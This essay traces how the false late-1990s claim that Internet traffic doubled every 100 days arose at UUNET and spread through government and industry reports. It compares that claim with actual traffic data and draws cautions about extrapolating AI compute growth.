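# What failed Internet traffic forecasts teach about extrapolating AI compute trends

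## Background: what the forecasts measured

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies, stock analysts, journalists and US government agencies repeated the claim that Internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. The best estimates put the doubling at about once a year. More than a dozen companies built networks for the faster rate, which left far more optical fiber than anyone could use. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article by Dreazen, cited the research firm TeleGeography's figure that only 2.7 percent of the installed fiber in the United States was in use. Prices collapsed, and most of the long-haul carriers filed for bankruptcy. People who forecast AI now cite the episode because AI compute doubles in months and the construction boom around it pays off only if demand keeps up.

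They do not all compare the same thing, though. *What If Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers?* compares the 100-day claim with forecasts of the electricity that AI data centers will need. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, instead used the revenue of Internet companies, which doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000 before its growth slowed about tenfold. He took this as one reason to expect AI revenue growth to slow as well. Revenue and traffic can grow at different rates. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, a study from AT&T's research laboratory, found no slowdown in traffic growth that could explain the telecom crash of 2000. Traffic kept roughly doubling each year, while investors gave up an expectation that had never matched actual traffic growth.

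### Traffic, capacity, utilization and demand

Traffic is the amount of data a network carries in a given time. Traffic on the backbone, the long-distance links that join the parts of the Internet, is usually measured in terabytes per month. Capacity is the most traffic the installed equipment could carry. Utilization is the share of capacity in use over a stated period. Demand is the amount of a service that users will buy at a given price.

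A link that can carry 100 units of data a day but carries only 20 has a capacity of 100, traffic of 20 and utilization of 20 percent. Demand depends on price, and in this example it is 20 units at the present price and 25 at half that price. If the owner halves the price, traffic rises by a quarter and income falls by three-eighths. If the owner instead adds an identical link at the present price, capacity doubles, utilization falls to 10 percent and traffic stays at 20. The owner could then truthfully say that the network had doubled in size, but anyone who thought this meant traffic would overestimate it by a factor of two.

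After 2000, real carriers faced falling prices like those in this example. Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002. The price cuts brought carriers more volume, but not enough revenue to cover their costs and debts.

A large volume of data also does not imply a large willingness to pay. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, American cell phone users generated about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, while US Internet backbones carried 20,000 to 35,000. Yet the cell phone industry took in about $49 billion that year, more than twice what basic Internet transport earned.

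Traffic is a fair measure of demand only while a link has spare capacity. Once the link is full, traffic records don't show any further demand. In May 1998, the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity from 45 to 90 megabits per second. Its press release reported afternoon use above 80 megabits per second, which suggested that the new link had filled at once. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily totals and found that on working days after the upgrade, utilization in the busier direction was between 31 and 37 percent, and traffic had grown by less than a third. The old link had been holding back some demand, but far less than the added capacity could carry. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because the press release gave a peak over an unstated period and the daily totals give a 24-hour average. This is why the definition includes the words "over a stated period".

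Low utilization does not prove waste. Odlyzko pointed out in *Internet growth* that people buy fast personal computers to get a quick response when they use them, and leave them idle more than 99 percent of the time. Companies that lease data links behave similarly.

Percentages of fiber capacity in use can refer to different totals. Dark fiber is installed optical fiber with no equipment sending light through it. A fiber that does carry light may use only a few of its possible wavelengths, or channels, and carriers keep some capacity in reserve to restore service after a failure. The 2.7 percent in Dreazen's article is a share of installed fiber. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* gives another TeleGeography estimate, that 10 percent of fibers carried traffic and that carriers had lit 10 percent of the channels in those fibers, or about 1 percent of all possible channels. Neither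 figure measures how much of a working link's capacity was used.

### Training compute and compute stock

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one AI model. The compute stock is the combined computing power of all AI chips installed at a given time, and forecasters often express it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The stock is a rate, in FLOP per second, so it is comparable to network capacity, while training compute is closer to traffic because it is work that chips have done. Neither measures demand for what the models do.

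Training compute and the number of chips a company owns can grow at different rates. A company can raise the training compute of its next model without buying more chips, by giving the run a larger share of the chips it has or by letting it run for longer.

Production of new chips is another separate quantity. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that manufacturers produced 2 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and 5 million in 2024, an increase by a factor of 2.5. Over the same year, the stock grew from 4 million to 8.5 million, a factor of about 2.1. The statement "AI compute is growing 2.5 times a year" would therefore be true only of new chips, not of the stock.

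Some AI timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability, use compute growth as an input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. Other timelines use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for algorithms that get more from each FLOP. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes several of these.

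### From doubling times to yearly growth

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate. If it is d days, the quantity doubles 365/d times in a year, and the yearly growth factor is

2^(365/d).

For 100 days the exponent is 3.65 and the factor about 12.6. For one year the exponent is 1 and the factor 2. For 5.2 months, the doubling time that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for the training compute of leading language models, the exponent is 12/5.2, or about 2.3, and the factor about 5. (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks such trends.)

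| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Percentage growth per year | Growth factor after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 1,500% | about 1,050,000 |
| 100 days | 12.6 | about 1,160% | about 311,700 |
| 4 months | 8 | 700% | about 32,800 |
| 5.2 months | 5 | about 400% | about 3,000 |
| 1 year | 2 | 100% | 32 |

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 311,700 in five years, while traffic that doubles every year grows by a factor of 32. A planner who assumed the first rate when the second was true would overestimate traffic after five years by a factor of nearly 10,000.

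People who repeated the claim often said "three or four months" as though the difference were small, but over five years, doubling every three months yields 32 times as much traffic as doubling every four. That factor equals the entire five-year growth under yearly doubling. Coffman and Odlyzko also used their term loosely, but they specified the range: "doubling each year" meant annual growth of 70 to 150 percent. Over five years, growth in that range multiplies traffic by between 14 and 98, far less than doubling every 100 days would.

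Percentages are easy to misread, because growth of 100 percent is a factor of 2 and growth of 1,000 percent is a factor of 11, not 10. Even careful readers make mistakes with compounding. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, treats the old claim as a fourfold overestimate each year, which is right for a four-month doubling, but puts the error after three years at 256 times. The error would be 64 times after three years and would reach 256 times after four.

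This arithmetic assumes that the rate stays constant. The formula converts a rate into a total but provides no evidence that the rate will last.

### Measurements, estimates and extrapolations

Traffic figures can be measurements, estimates or extrapolations. Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the main US backbone, which had good instruments, and measured traffic that December was 16.3 terabytes. Commercial carriers then took over the backbone and mostly kept their statistics private, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate later traffic from partial data. They could give only ranges, based on evidence that Odlyzko admitted was often circumstantial. Extrapolating means assuming that a past growth rate will hold in a period nobody has observed yet, so an extrapolation can fail even when it starts from excellent data.

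Because it is in the present tense, "traffic doubles every 100 days" could be a statement of fact, an estimate or an extrapolation. *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry et al.), a US Department of Commerce report of April 1998, used the figure twice. Page 2 gives it as a fact, in a list of examples of the past year's growth, while page 8 gives it as an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fiber company Level 3, used the figure to extrapolate. He told financial analysts that a doubling every three or four months proved that the supply of US fiber could not meet demand within the next few years. Odlyzko found no hard data behind the claimed growth rate.

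Figures for AI compute also need to be sorted into estimates and extrapolations. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth since 2020 is an estimate of the past. Its statement on the same page that such trends appear set to continue through 2030 is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* defends that extrapolation at length and gives the most likely reasons the trends would break: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, or the automation of AI research itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* is more cautious. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, but that the evidence was too limited for a stable trend line.

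A single table can contain both estimates and forecasts. Dean's figures for the compute stock run from 2023 to 2027 in one row, ending at 100 million H100-equivalents. He published them in April 2025, so the figures for 2023 and 2024 are estimates and the later ones are forecasts.

None of this makes extrapolation a mistake in itself. Coffman and Odlyzko extrapolated as well, and thought it reasonable to expect yearly doubling for the rest of the decade. The errors at issue are narrower:

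- Anchoring on an unrepresentative rate: taking the growth of a short, unusual period for the normal rate.
- Relying on interested sources: accepting a figure from someone who gains if others believe it, without an independent check.
- Mistaking capacity for demand: reading growth in what equipment could carry or compute as growth in what users want and will pay for.

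## How the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days arose and spread

The claim came from UUNET, a Virginia backbone company owned by the telephone company WorldCom. In the late 1990s its chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, and its chief executive, John Sidgmore, told conferences and reporters that growth was close to tenfold a year. They mostly meant the capacity of their own network. By the time the figure appeared in a US government report, it described the traffic of the whole Internet.

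### What UUNET measured

In *The future of the Internet*, a talk at Stanford University, O'Dell (2000) explained that the doubling originally referred to capacity measured in OC12 route-miles. This was what UUNET was counting when it spoke of its capacity doubling "every four months or so". An OC12 is a link that carries 622 megabits per second, and each mile of it counts as one route-mile. Each mile of a link four times as fast counts as four. O'Dell wanted the unit to include distance because even a very fast link would have few uses if it were a millimeter long.

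His evidence was a set of maps of the company's network. They showed about 38,000 route-miles in mid-1998 and a little over 250,000 in mid-1999, roughly a sevenfold increase. At that rate capacity doubles about every 130 days, which is near O'Dell's four months but slower than 100 days. The result also depends on the unit, because adding longer routes raises route-miles even if customers send no more data.

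Sidgmore's public statements were broader. According to InternetNews' *Networld + Interop*, he told a trade show that the Internet industry's bandwidth requirements were doubling every three and a half months, or growing 1,000 percent a year. In the newspaper interview *Uunet's John Sidgmore preaches his technological gospel to Yvonne Chan*, Chan wrote that the Internet itself doubled in size every 3.5 months. The 1,000 percent figure is about right, because a quantity that doubles every 3.5 months grows by a factor of 10.8 in a year. But "bandwidth requirements" can mean capacity or traffic, and the "size" of the Internet can mean many things. Chan was paraphrasing, so Sidgmore may have been more specific.

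Experts misunderstood Sidgmore too. In *off-topic*, a discussion on the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) described an exchange at the Vortex98 conference in May 1998. The engineer Bob Lucky thought Sidgmore's talk had been about traffic and asked him how fast it was growing. Sidgmore thought the question was about capacity and answered with capacity figures, and neither man noticed the misunderstanding. In the same talk, Sidgmore had said fairly plainly that UUNET was gaining market share and that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly, so his listeners had some warning against applying his rate to the whole Internet.

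### Inktomi and the Commerce Department

The figure next appeared in a 1997 white paper from Inktomi, which sold caching software. The software kept copies of popular web pages close to users so that the backbone carried fewer repeat downloads, and fast traffic growth was a good argument for buying it. The white paper had disappeared from the Web by 2010, but Odlyzko had kept a copy and told the NANOG list that it attributed the claim to O'Dell.

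The white paper's data were already old, going no further than the end of 1996, according to *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1999). A two-year spurt in which Internet traffic grew about tenfold a year ended at the same time. If O'Dell's figure came from those two years, it may once have described traffic fairly, and the mistake was to keep using it. If it was instead a figure for UUNET's capacity, it was never a measurement of Internet traffic. Odlyzko's account of the white paper does not settle which is true.

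The Commerce Department's April 1998 report turned a supplier's figure into an official one. Margherio and colleagues used the claim on pages 2 and 8, and their notes to both passages cite only the Inktomi white paper. In the note to page 2, they add that the white paper cites data from UUNET, and they define traffic as the total number of bits going across the network. The claim was now explicitly about traffic, and it covered the whole Internet. The only evidence for it was a software company's paper with data from a single carrier that were more than fifteen months old.

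TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post, wrongly traces the figure to a telephone interview in December 1997 with John Osborn of JD Power and Associates, a market research firm known for its surveys of car buyers. The blogger evidently looked up the right note number in the wrong list. The traffic claim on page 2 of the Commerce report cites note 6, but the Osborn interview is note 6 in the appendix on retail sales, which has its own numbering. The notes around it are about car dealerships and websites that sell cars. The main text refers to Osborn only in note 88, for a projection that accompanies an article about buying cars online.

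Margherio and colleagues warned on page 2 that reliable economy-wide statistics on the Internet were hard to find, but they could have roughly checked UUNET's estimate against their own data. A table beside the estimate on page 8 shows that the number of computers connected to the Internet rose by about half, from 12.9 million in July 1996 to 19.5 million in July 1997. If traffic had doubled every 100 days over that year, it would have grown by a factor of 12.6, and the average computer would have had to send and receive roughly eight times as much data as a year earlier. That was conceivable, because web pages were including more pictures, but it needed an explanation, and they gave none on page 8.

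### Repetition after April 1998

The Associated Press story about the report opened with the traffic figure and attributed it to "the government" rather than to UUNET. Readers might have discounted an estimate from a company that sold bandwidth, but they had no such reason to discount one from the Commerce Department. Curt (1998), in *Internet Info for Real People*, a column in a Connecticut weekly, noted a month after the report came out that quotations from it had "ricocheted through mass media", and that the sentence about 100 days was the one that stuck. According to TaoSecurity, Commerce officials repeated the claim in speech after speech.

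Later speakers changed both the number and the quantity. Odlyzko, in *Internet traffic growth*, a set of slides from his time at AT&T's research laboratory, collected several examples:

- Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, wrote in a book published in 2000 that "data traffic was doubling every 90 days" in 1999. Data traffic is a wider category than Internet traffic, because it includes the private lines that companies lease between their offices. Odlyzko estimated that data traffic as a whole had grown by only 30 to 40 percent a year from 1990 to 1998 and was then speeding up toward 100 percent. Doubling every 90 days would be growth of more than 1,500 percent.
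- *Business Week* wrote in October 2000 that Internet traffic was doubling every three months.
- Keith Mitchell, the head of the London Internet Exchange (LINX), where network companies meet to exchange traffic, said in March 2000 that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so".

Mitchell's claim was about a single exchange, LINX, which published its own statistics, so anyone could check it. Over the year up to his statement, LINX traffic took more than 200 days to double, so it grew by a factor of at most 3.5. Doubling every 100 days would have meant growth by a factor of 12.6.

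### Contradictions in plain sight

Anyone who compared UUNET's own statements could have seen that they were hard to reconcile. In an early 1998 interview, Sidgmore said that WorldCom's Internet revenue was about doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold each year. At those rates, revenue per unit of bandwidth would fall by a factor of five each year. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that UUNET's prices had not fallen recently, and certainly not by that much. They concluded that both figures could be correct only if something unusual was happening to the WorldCom network.

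Either UUNET was installing bandwidth much faster than it was selling it, or it needed far more bandwidth for each unit sold. In either case, the tenfold figure did not measure what customers were buying. The network's costs could also rise much faster than its income, which should have interested investors.

The contradiction was even plainer in *Switching gears*, a report from the bank CIBC dated June 27, 2001. Its title page stated that Internet traffic was "still doubling every 100 days", and its four authors repeated the claim several times in the text. Odlyzko pointed out in *Comments on the Larry Roberts and Caspian Networks study* that two exhibits in the same report show traffic growing only slightly faster than twofold a year. The report's authors apparently didn't compare the two rates. An equipment maker who relied on the title page would have expected traffic to be more than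 twelve times as large by the following summer, rather than the little more than twice as large implied by the exhibits.

Odlyzko wrote a paper about this kind of failure, *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences*, and sent the abstract to the NANOG list in August 2010. He argues that gullibility is the main cause of financial bubbles. In his view, the authorities who might be expected to stop a bubble are often among the most gullible, so regulators need an objective measure of gullibility that is independent of their own judgment. His main example is the 100-day claim. He writes that large classes of business and technology leaders lost the ability to understand compound interest, and then could no longer tell 2 from 10. He thinks researchers could detect such lapses and build an index from them, though he concedes that it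 would miss some bubbles and give some false alarms.

The CIBC report is good evidence that people repeated the claim without doing the arithmetic, but weaker evidence that they were gullible, because people also repeat figures that they have never thought about or that they find useful. Odlyzko asked insiders what they had really believed.

### Why people who knew better kept quiet

Along with the abstract, Odlyzko sent the NANOG list a request for recollections. He asked how fast the engineers and their colleagues had thought traffic was growing at the time, and how they had reacted to UUNET's claim. He also asked for dates and old emails where possible, and promised confidentiality to anyone who wanted it. Replies came on the list, in private emails and in long telephone calls. Because the respondents to this informal survey chose themselves and were recalling events from ten or more years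 earlier, the reasons they gave are more useful than a count of how many held each view.

Odlyzko's summary of the replies describes two groups. People who had entered the field late, or had worked at small Internet providers, tended to take the claim seriously, since it matched what they had seen at work. One of them had increased a business's traffic a thousandfold in two years, or more than thirtyfold a year. A small network that starts from almost nothing can grow this fast, but these engineers often assumed that their experience was typical. Few of them gave the global figure much thought, because they were too busy keeping their own networks running.

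Engineers who had been in the field since the early 1990s, or who worked at large carriers, were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They used phrases like "blowing smoke" and "rolling our eyes" when they described UUNET's announcements. They had no access to UUNET's records, but they could watch the traffic between UUNET and their own networks. Salespeople told them which customers UUNET was winning and losing, and suppliers told them how much equipment it was receiving. None of this fitted the 100-day claim for either traffic or capacity. On their own networks, they saw traffic settling into a regular pattern of doubling, or slightly more, each year.

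Loyalty was one of several reasons they did not say so in public. The senior engineers were a small group who knew each other, and several told Odlyzko that it had seemed wrong to criticize one of their own in front of outsiders or newcomers.

Fear of looking weak also kept companies from correcting the claim. Senior managers at Genuity, a backbone company, decided that a correction would hurt the business. If Genuity had announced that its traffic was doubling every year while everyone believed the Internet was growing tenfold a year, outsiders would have concluded it was losing market share. A company could safely publish a normal growth rate only after the public knew what was normal, and the public could learn that only from companies like Genuity.

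The claim was also useful inside companies. In the mid-1990s, when traffic was growing that fast, it pushed equipment makers and local telephone companies to work harder. Later it helped managers in disputes over money and influence, because expansion plans got little scrutiny when people believed the Internet was exploding. Roland Perry (2010), replying in the same discussion, wrote that such a figure prepares senior managers and investors for the news that the equipment they have just paid for will soon need replacing.

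One respondent said that engineers at an Internet provider routinely doubled the marketing department's forecasts before the growth spurt of 1995–96, but that at the peak of the bubble the marketing department demanded twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary. Odlyzko was still trying to confirm this story when he passed it on.

Odlyzko had seen the claim's appeal at AT&T. At the end of 2000, the managers of WorldNet, AT&T's Internet service, called him to a meeting. They had been telling customers that Internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, and some customers had asked why Coffman and Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T's own laboratory, said it was doubling each year. The managers had never heard of their work, although the two had publicized it within the company.

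Odlyzko persuaded them with his published evidence and further data from inside AT&T, and they agreed to stop repeating the claim. He was surprised that many people in the room, including engineers, seemed disappointed. They should have been pleased, because AT&T's own Internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year while traffic on the whole Internet was growing twofold, so AT&T's market share was doubling every year. If the whole Internet had been growing tenfold, AT&T would have been losing more than half its share every year. But many of them had believed in the boom, and saying that AT&T was falling behind had been a good way to get more money from the corporation.

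AT&T also kept useful figures from the public. Odlyzko wrote in 2001 that he and Coffman had known the company's traffic growth rate for some time but did not have permission to publish it. An AT&T spokesperson finally gave the rate as about threefold a year.

Odlyzko calls this "information viscosity", meaning that important and relevant information is available but does not spread widely. His other example is corporate data networks. Most links were nearly idle, and the better engineers knew it, but top managers believed the links were congested. An engineer who wanted an upgrade would report 80 percent utilization without mentioning that the figure applied to one important link at its busiest hour. Odlyzko wrote that few people were lying, but many had reasons to keep their superiors deluded.

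Odlyzko concludes that information viscosity undermines much of modern economics, especially the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information. His own publications are better evidence for this than the engineers' silence, because the usual form of the hypothesis covers only public information. He and Coffman published their estimate that traffic was doubling every year in the journal *First Monday*, where anyone could read it, in October 1998, well before share prices peaked. Odlyzko recalled that the estimate was "extremely controversial" because it contradicted a figure that nearly everyone accepted. An investor in 1998 would have had to choose between two researchers working from partial data and a US government report that agreed with the largest backbone company.

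The silence may also have been less complete than Odlyzko's summary suggests. He wrote that the senior engineers did not discuss the matter openly even on the NANOG list. But in a December 2000 message, which Gregory Soo (2000) copied into a post headed *pretty cool paper re "myth of Internet growth numbers"*, list member Sean Donelan recalled that the list had discussed the claim extensively when it first appeared a couple of years earlier. He also recalled that members had traced it to a comment by O'Dell and decided that, at best, someone had taken the comment far out of context. If Donelan was right, the correction did circulate, but only among people who already doubted the claim.

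### How much of the blame belongs to O'Dell

Some of the engineers who answered Odlyzko thought he was being unfair to O'Dell. Jessica Yu (2010) had worked at UUNET and heard O'Dell speak there. She recalled that he talked about traffic doubling every 100 days, but she understood him to mean UUNET's traffic. She pointed out that no company could collect statistics for the whole Internet, so he could only have been describing his own network. If his statistics came from a short period of abnormal growth, she argued, he had made a poor forecast from real data, and it was wrong to assume he had misled anyone on purpose.

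Odlyzko accepted most of this. As far as he knew, O'Dell and Sidgmore had always spoken about UUNET alone, and he called it a mystery that the press and the public had applied their figures to the entire Internet. But he asked Yu whether she was sure that O'Dell had been talking about traffic, because the records he had seen were nearly all about capacity. The distinction matters to the defense because the network maps that O'Dell showed at Stanford roughly fit "doubling every four months" for UUNET's capacity, while there is much less support for the 100-day figure for its traffic. Min (2010), another engineer in the discussion, remembered data on the traffic that UUNET exchanged directly with other networks, which had shown growth of "3.5 x for roughly two years". Whether that means 3.5 times a year or 3.5 times in total, it is far below the factor of 12.6 a year implied by doubling every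 100 days.

Randy Bush, a veteran of the list, instead recalled O'Dell saying that traffic doubled every nine months, and said that O'Dell remembered it the same way when asked. That is growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is at the top of the range that Coffman and Odlyzko counted as "doubling each year". If O'Dell did say this, he was close to right and someone else introduced the error. Odlyzko replied that memories are unreliable and that he had never seen a nine-month claim from anyone at WorldCom or UUNET. His evidence against it was the Commerce report and the Inktomi white paper, both from the period in question. Christopher Morrow (2010) passed on another account, in which the person responsible for the data inside the company said that somebody had misinterpreted his numbers. Morrow had read this on a different mailing list about two years earlier, so it is third-hand.

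O'Dell also corrected the confusion publicly in a November 2000 email, two and a half years after the Commerce report. In the email, which Soo's post reproduces, he complained that people still did not understand the difference between traffic and capacity, and said that UUNET's traffic was doubling only once a year. Bill St. Arnaud of CANARIE, the Canadian research network, circulated the email and admitted that he had been as guilty as anyone of confusing the two.

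UUNET as a company is harder to excuse. In September 2000, two months before O'Dell's email, its chief operating officer Kevin Boyne said that "Internet usage has doubled every three months" over the past five years. The defense that O'Dell's colleagues make for him does not cover this statement, because Boyne was describing usage of the whole Internet rather than UUNET's capacity.

### Investment and crash

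Companies spent heavily on the expectation that this growth would continue. The *Economist*, as quoted by TaoSecurity, reported Odlyzko's estimate that transmission capacity rose 500-fold in the four years from the beginning of 1998, because the amount of fiber in the ground increased fivefold and better equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much. He estimated that demand only quadrupled over the same period. (This is less than the growth of Internet traffic alone, presumably because it includes telephone calls and private lines, which grew more slowly.) Odlyzko put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index peaked at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, according to EconPort, an economics education site, and then collapsed. Many estimates of the losses in telecommunications were around $1 trillion.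 The 100-day claim was not the only cause of the wider stock market crash. EconPort's possible explanations include poor Christmas sales at online stores and a drop in technology spending after companies had prepared their computers for the year 2000. But the claim mattered a great deal to telecommunications companies, because many had based their business plans on growth of eightfold or sixteenfold a year. Odlyzko wrote in 2001 that such plans "could not survive in an environment of 2x growth per year".

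## What Internet traffic actually did

From 1990 to 2001, traffic on the US backbone roughly doubled every year, except in 1995 and 1996, when it grew about a hundredfold in two years. The table shows how much data the backbone carried each December. Coffman and Odlyzko compiled the figures up to 2000, and *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* (Odlyzko, 2002) added the 2001 figure.

| December | Terabytes per month | Kind of figure |
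|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | Extrapolated back from March 1991 |
| 1991 | 2.0 | Measured |
| 1992 | 4.4 | Measured |
| 1993 | 8.3 | Measured |
| 1994 | 16.3 | Measured |
| 1995 | unknown | None |
| 1996 | 1,500 | Estimate |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | Estimate |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | Estimate |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | Estimate |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | Estimate |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | Estimate |

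From 1990 to 1994 traffic grew 16-fold, or by a factor of 2.0 a year. Over the next two years it grew 92-fold, or by a factor of 9.6 a year, doubling about every 112 days. From 1997 to 2001 it grew 10- to 28-fold, depending on which ends of the ranges are right, or by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 a year. The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days was therefore nearly true from 1994 to 1996, but that period had ended before the Commerce Department published the claim.

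### The spurt of 1995 and 1996

The hundredfold figure relies on rough estimates of traffic at both the start and the end of the period. By late 1994 traffic was already moving from the government-funded backbone to commercial ones. A statistics page that Henning Schulzrinne kept at Columbia University puts the government backbone's share at 70 percent. If so, the whole Internet carried about 23 terabytes a month, and traffic grew about 64-fold over the two years, doubling every four months.

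The estimate for December 1996 is even less reliable, but the spurt is not in doubt. Odlyzko's *Comments on the Larry Roberts and Caspian Networks study of Internet traffic* derives a lower bound from the public exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. Their published readings totaled about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996, and little traffic crossed more than one of them, so the Internet must have carried at least that much. Even at that lower bound, traffic grew from 23 to 500 terabytes a month in eighteen months, doubling about every four months.

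Nobody knows how the growth was divided between 1995 and 1996. In a November 1997 email on Schulzrinne's page, Vint Cerf, then at the carrier MCI, wrote that traffic on MCI's backbone was growing 100 percent a year, after 500 percent the year before. Weekly traffic at an unnamed provider tripled in the year to November 1996 and rose 90 percent in the next. If these two networks were typical, growth in 1996 was already well below tenfold, and traffic grew faster in 1995. Caslon Analytics quotes Cerf later doubting that traffic ever grew at 300 to 400 percent a year, although he had reported 500 percent for MCI.

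Coffman and Odlyzko trace the spurt to four connected changes. Browsers became easy enough for many more people to use. Subscribers to online services such as AOL and CompuServe started using the Internet. Web pages full of graphics replaced text, which raised the data rate of a typical connected user from a few hundred bits per second to a few thousand. Flat monthly fees tripled the time users spent online. These changes could not keep multiplying traffic at the same rate, because a subscriber can join the Internet only once and a day has only so many hours. The networks could carry the extra load because the Internet was still tiny and ran on the much larger telephone system's infrastructure.

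Places that already had fast connections should then have seen a smaller spurt, and they did. The longest reliable series, reproduced in Odlyzko's *The Exaflood*, comes from ESnet, the research network of the US Department of Energy. ESnet accepted 2.82 terabytes in June 1995 and 2.81 in June 1996. Coffman and Odlyzko's data also show traffic growing about threefold during 1995, far less than tenfold, at both the University of Waterloo and Merit, a network for schools and universities in Michigan. They saw nothing anomalous at either, which is a little too strong given threefold growth.

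### Estimating traffic from fragments

The National Science Foundation stopped publishing traffic statistics in April 1995, when it closed its backbone. MCI kept publishing traffic figures until WorldCom bought the company and Cable & Wireless took over its backbone. By 2001 AboveNet was the only large US provider with detailed public statistics. The Justice Department had collected precise data from the carriers in early 2000, while reviewing WorldCom's attempt to buy Sprint, but did not release them.

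In their 1998 paper, Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the traffic of December 1997 in several ways and checked whether the answers agreed.

The first step was to estimate the minimum traffic. About 20 million home accounts were each online for 25 hours a month and received about 5,000 bits per second while connected, which comes to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes did, so total traffic should have been at least 2,000 terabytes a month.

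A second estimate came from the public exchange points, which carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that 50 percent of all backbone traffic stayed within a single provider's network, and that 40 percent of the rest passed through private connections between providers. The public exchange points would then have carried 30 percent of the total, putting total backbone traffic at about 4,000 terabytes a month. They warned that the 50 percent guess could easily be too high. If only 40 percent of traffic stayed within one provider, the total would fall to about 3,300 terabytes.

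A third estimate comes from MCI, which reported traffic of 170 terabytes a week, or about 740 a month. Observers put its share of backbone traffic at 20 to 30 percent, which implies a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month.

These results agree well for such crude methods, but the methods did less well for 1996. The estimate from the exchange points was 1,800 terabytes a month for the middle of that year, more than the 1,500 in the table for December.

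Estimating the growth rate of traffic takes fewer guesses than estimating its total, because an unknown market share cancels out if it stays constant. Between mid-1996 and the end of 1997, traffic through the exchange points grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and MCI's by about 2.1. But either share could have changed. Providers were moving traffic to private connections, so figures from the exchange points would tend to understate growth, while figures from a carrier that was gaining customers would overstate it. Because of these uncertainties, the estimated "doubling" covers anything from 70 to 150 percent growth a year.

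The later rows of the table add little evidence for that rate. From 1997 on, the lower end of the range doubles exactly every year, from 2,500 to 40,000, which suggests that these figures were calculated by applying a growth rate to a starting estimate rather than by estimating each year's total afresh. The note on sources in Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* describes everything after 1994 as extrapolation from limited evidence. Individual networks provide better evidence. The traffic of Telstra, Australia's largest carrier, almost exactly doubled each year from November 1997 to November 2000. Genuity's grew by a steady factor of 2.2 a year for three and a half years. Traffic on Hewlett-Packard's internal network doubled yearly until at least September 1998, when it exceeded what the whole US backbone had carried in 1994.

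The sum of traffic on all of AboveNet's links grew about 200 percent a year between March 1999 and April 2001. That figure probably overstates the growth in traffic, because the sum counts a packet once for each link it crosses, and packets probably crossed more links as AboveNet expanded to Japan and Europe during that period.

### Larry Roberts's rival estimate

In August 2001 Larry Roberts announced that Internet traffic was growing fourfold a year. He had led the team that designed the Arpanet, the Internet's forerunner, and was then chief technology officer of Caspian Networks, a start-up developing routers for large carriers. According to Lightwave's *Internet still growing dramatically, says Caspian Networks' CTO* (2001), he signed non-disclosure agreements with the 19 largest carriers and asked them for their network layouts, traffic and the utilization of their main links. He took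 samples in April 2000, October 2000 and April 2001. He then used the loads on the main links to calculate how much traffic had entered each network, which he said he knew "exactly how to back-compute" (MediaPost, *An Awful Lot of Petabits*).

In principle, Roberts's method was better than Coffman and Odlyzko's, because he had data from inside the carriers while they relied on press releases and readings from exchange points. But nobody else could check his data, and no carrier vouched for them. In *Re*, a message to the NANOG list, the network researcher k claffy (2001) asked whether anyone knew what data he had used, and compared the results to the output of a random number generator.

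Odlyzko went through the presentation slide by slide and objected, among other things, to how it measured traffic. Roberts used 95th-percentile traffic, the level a link stays below 95 percent of the time, while Odlyzko counted bytes. A link with an average utilization of 6 percent can have a 95th-percentile figure anywhere from about 1 percent to 100 percent. But on large backbone links the figure is usually about 1.5 times the average, so Odlyzko did not think the difference in measures explained the gap. He thought Roberts might have measured the growth of capacity instead of traffic. eWeek did describe the data as information about the carriers' "data-carrying capacity", although Roberts himself had complained that others confused capacity with traffic.

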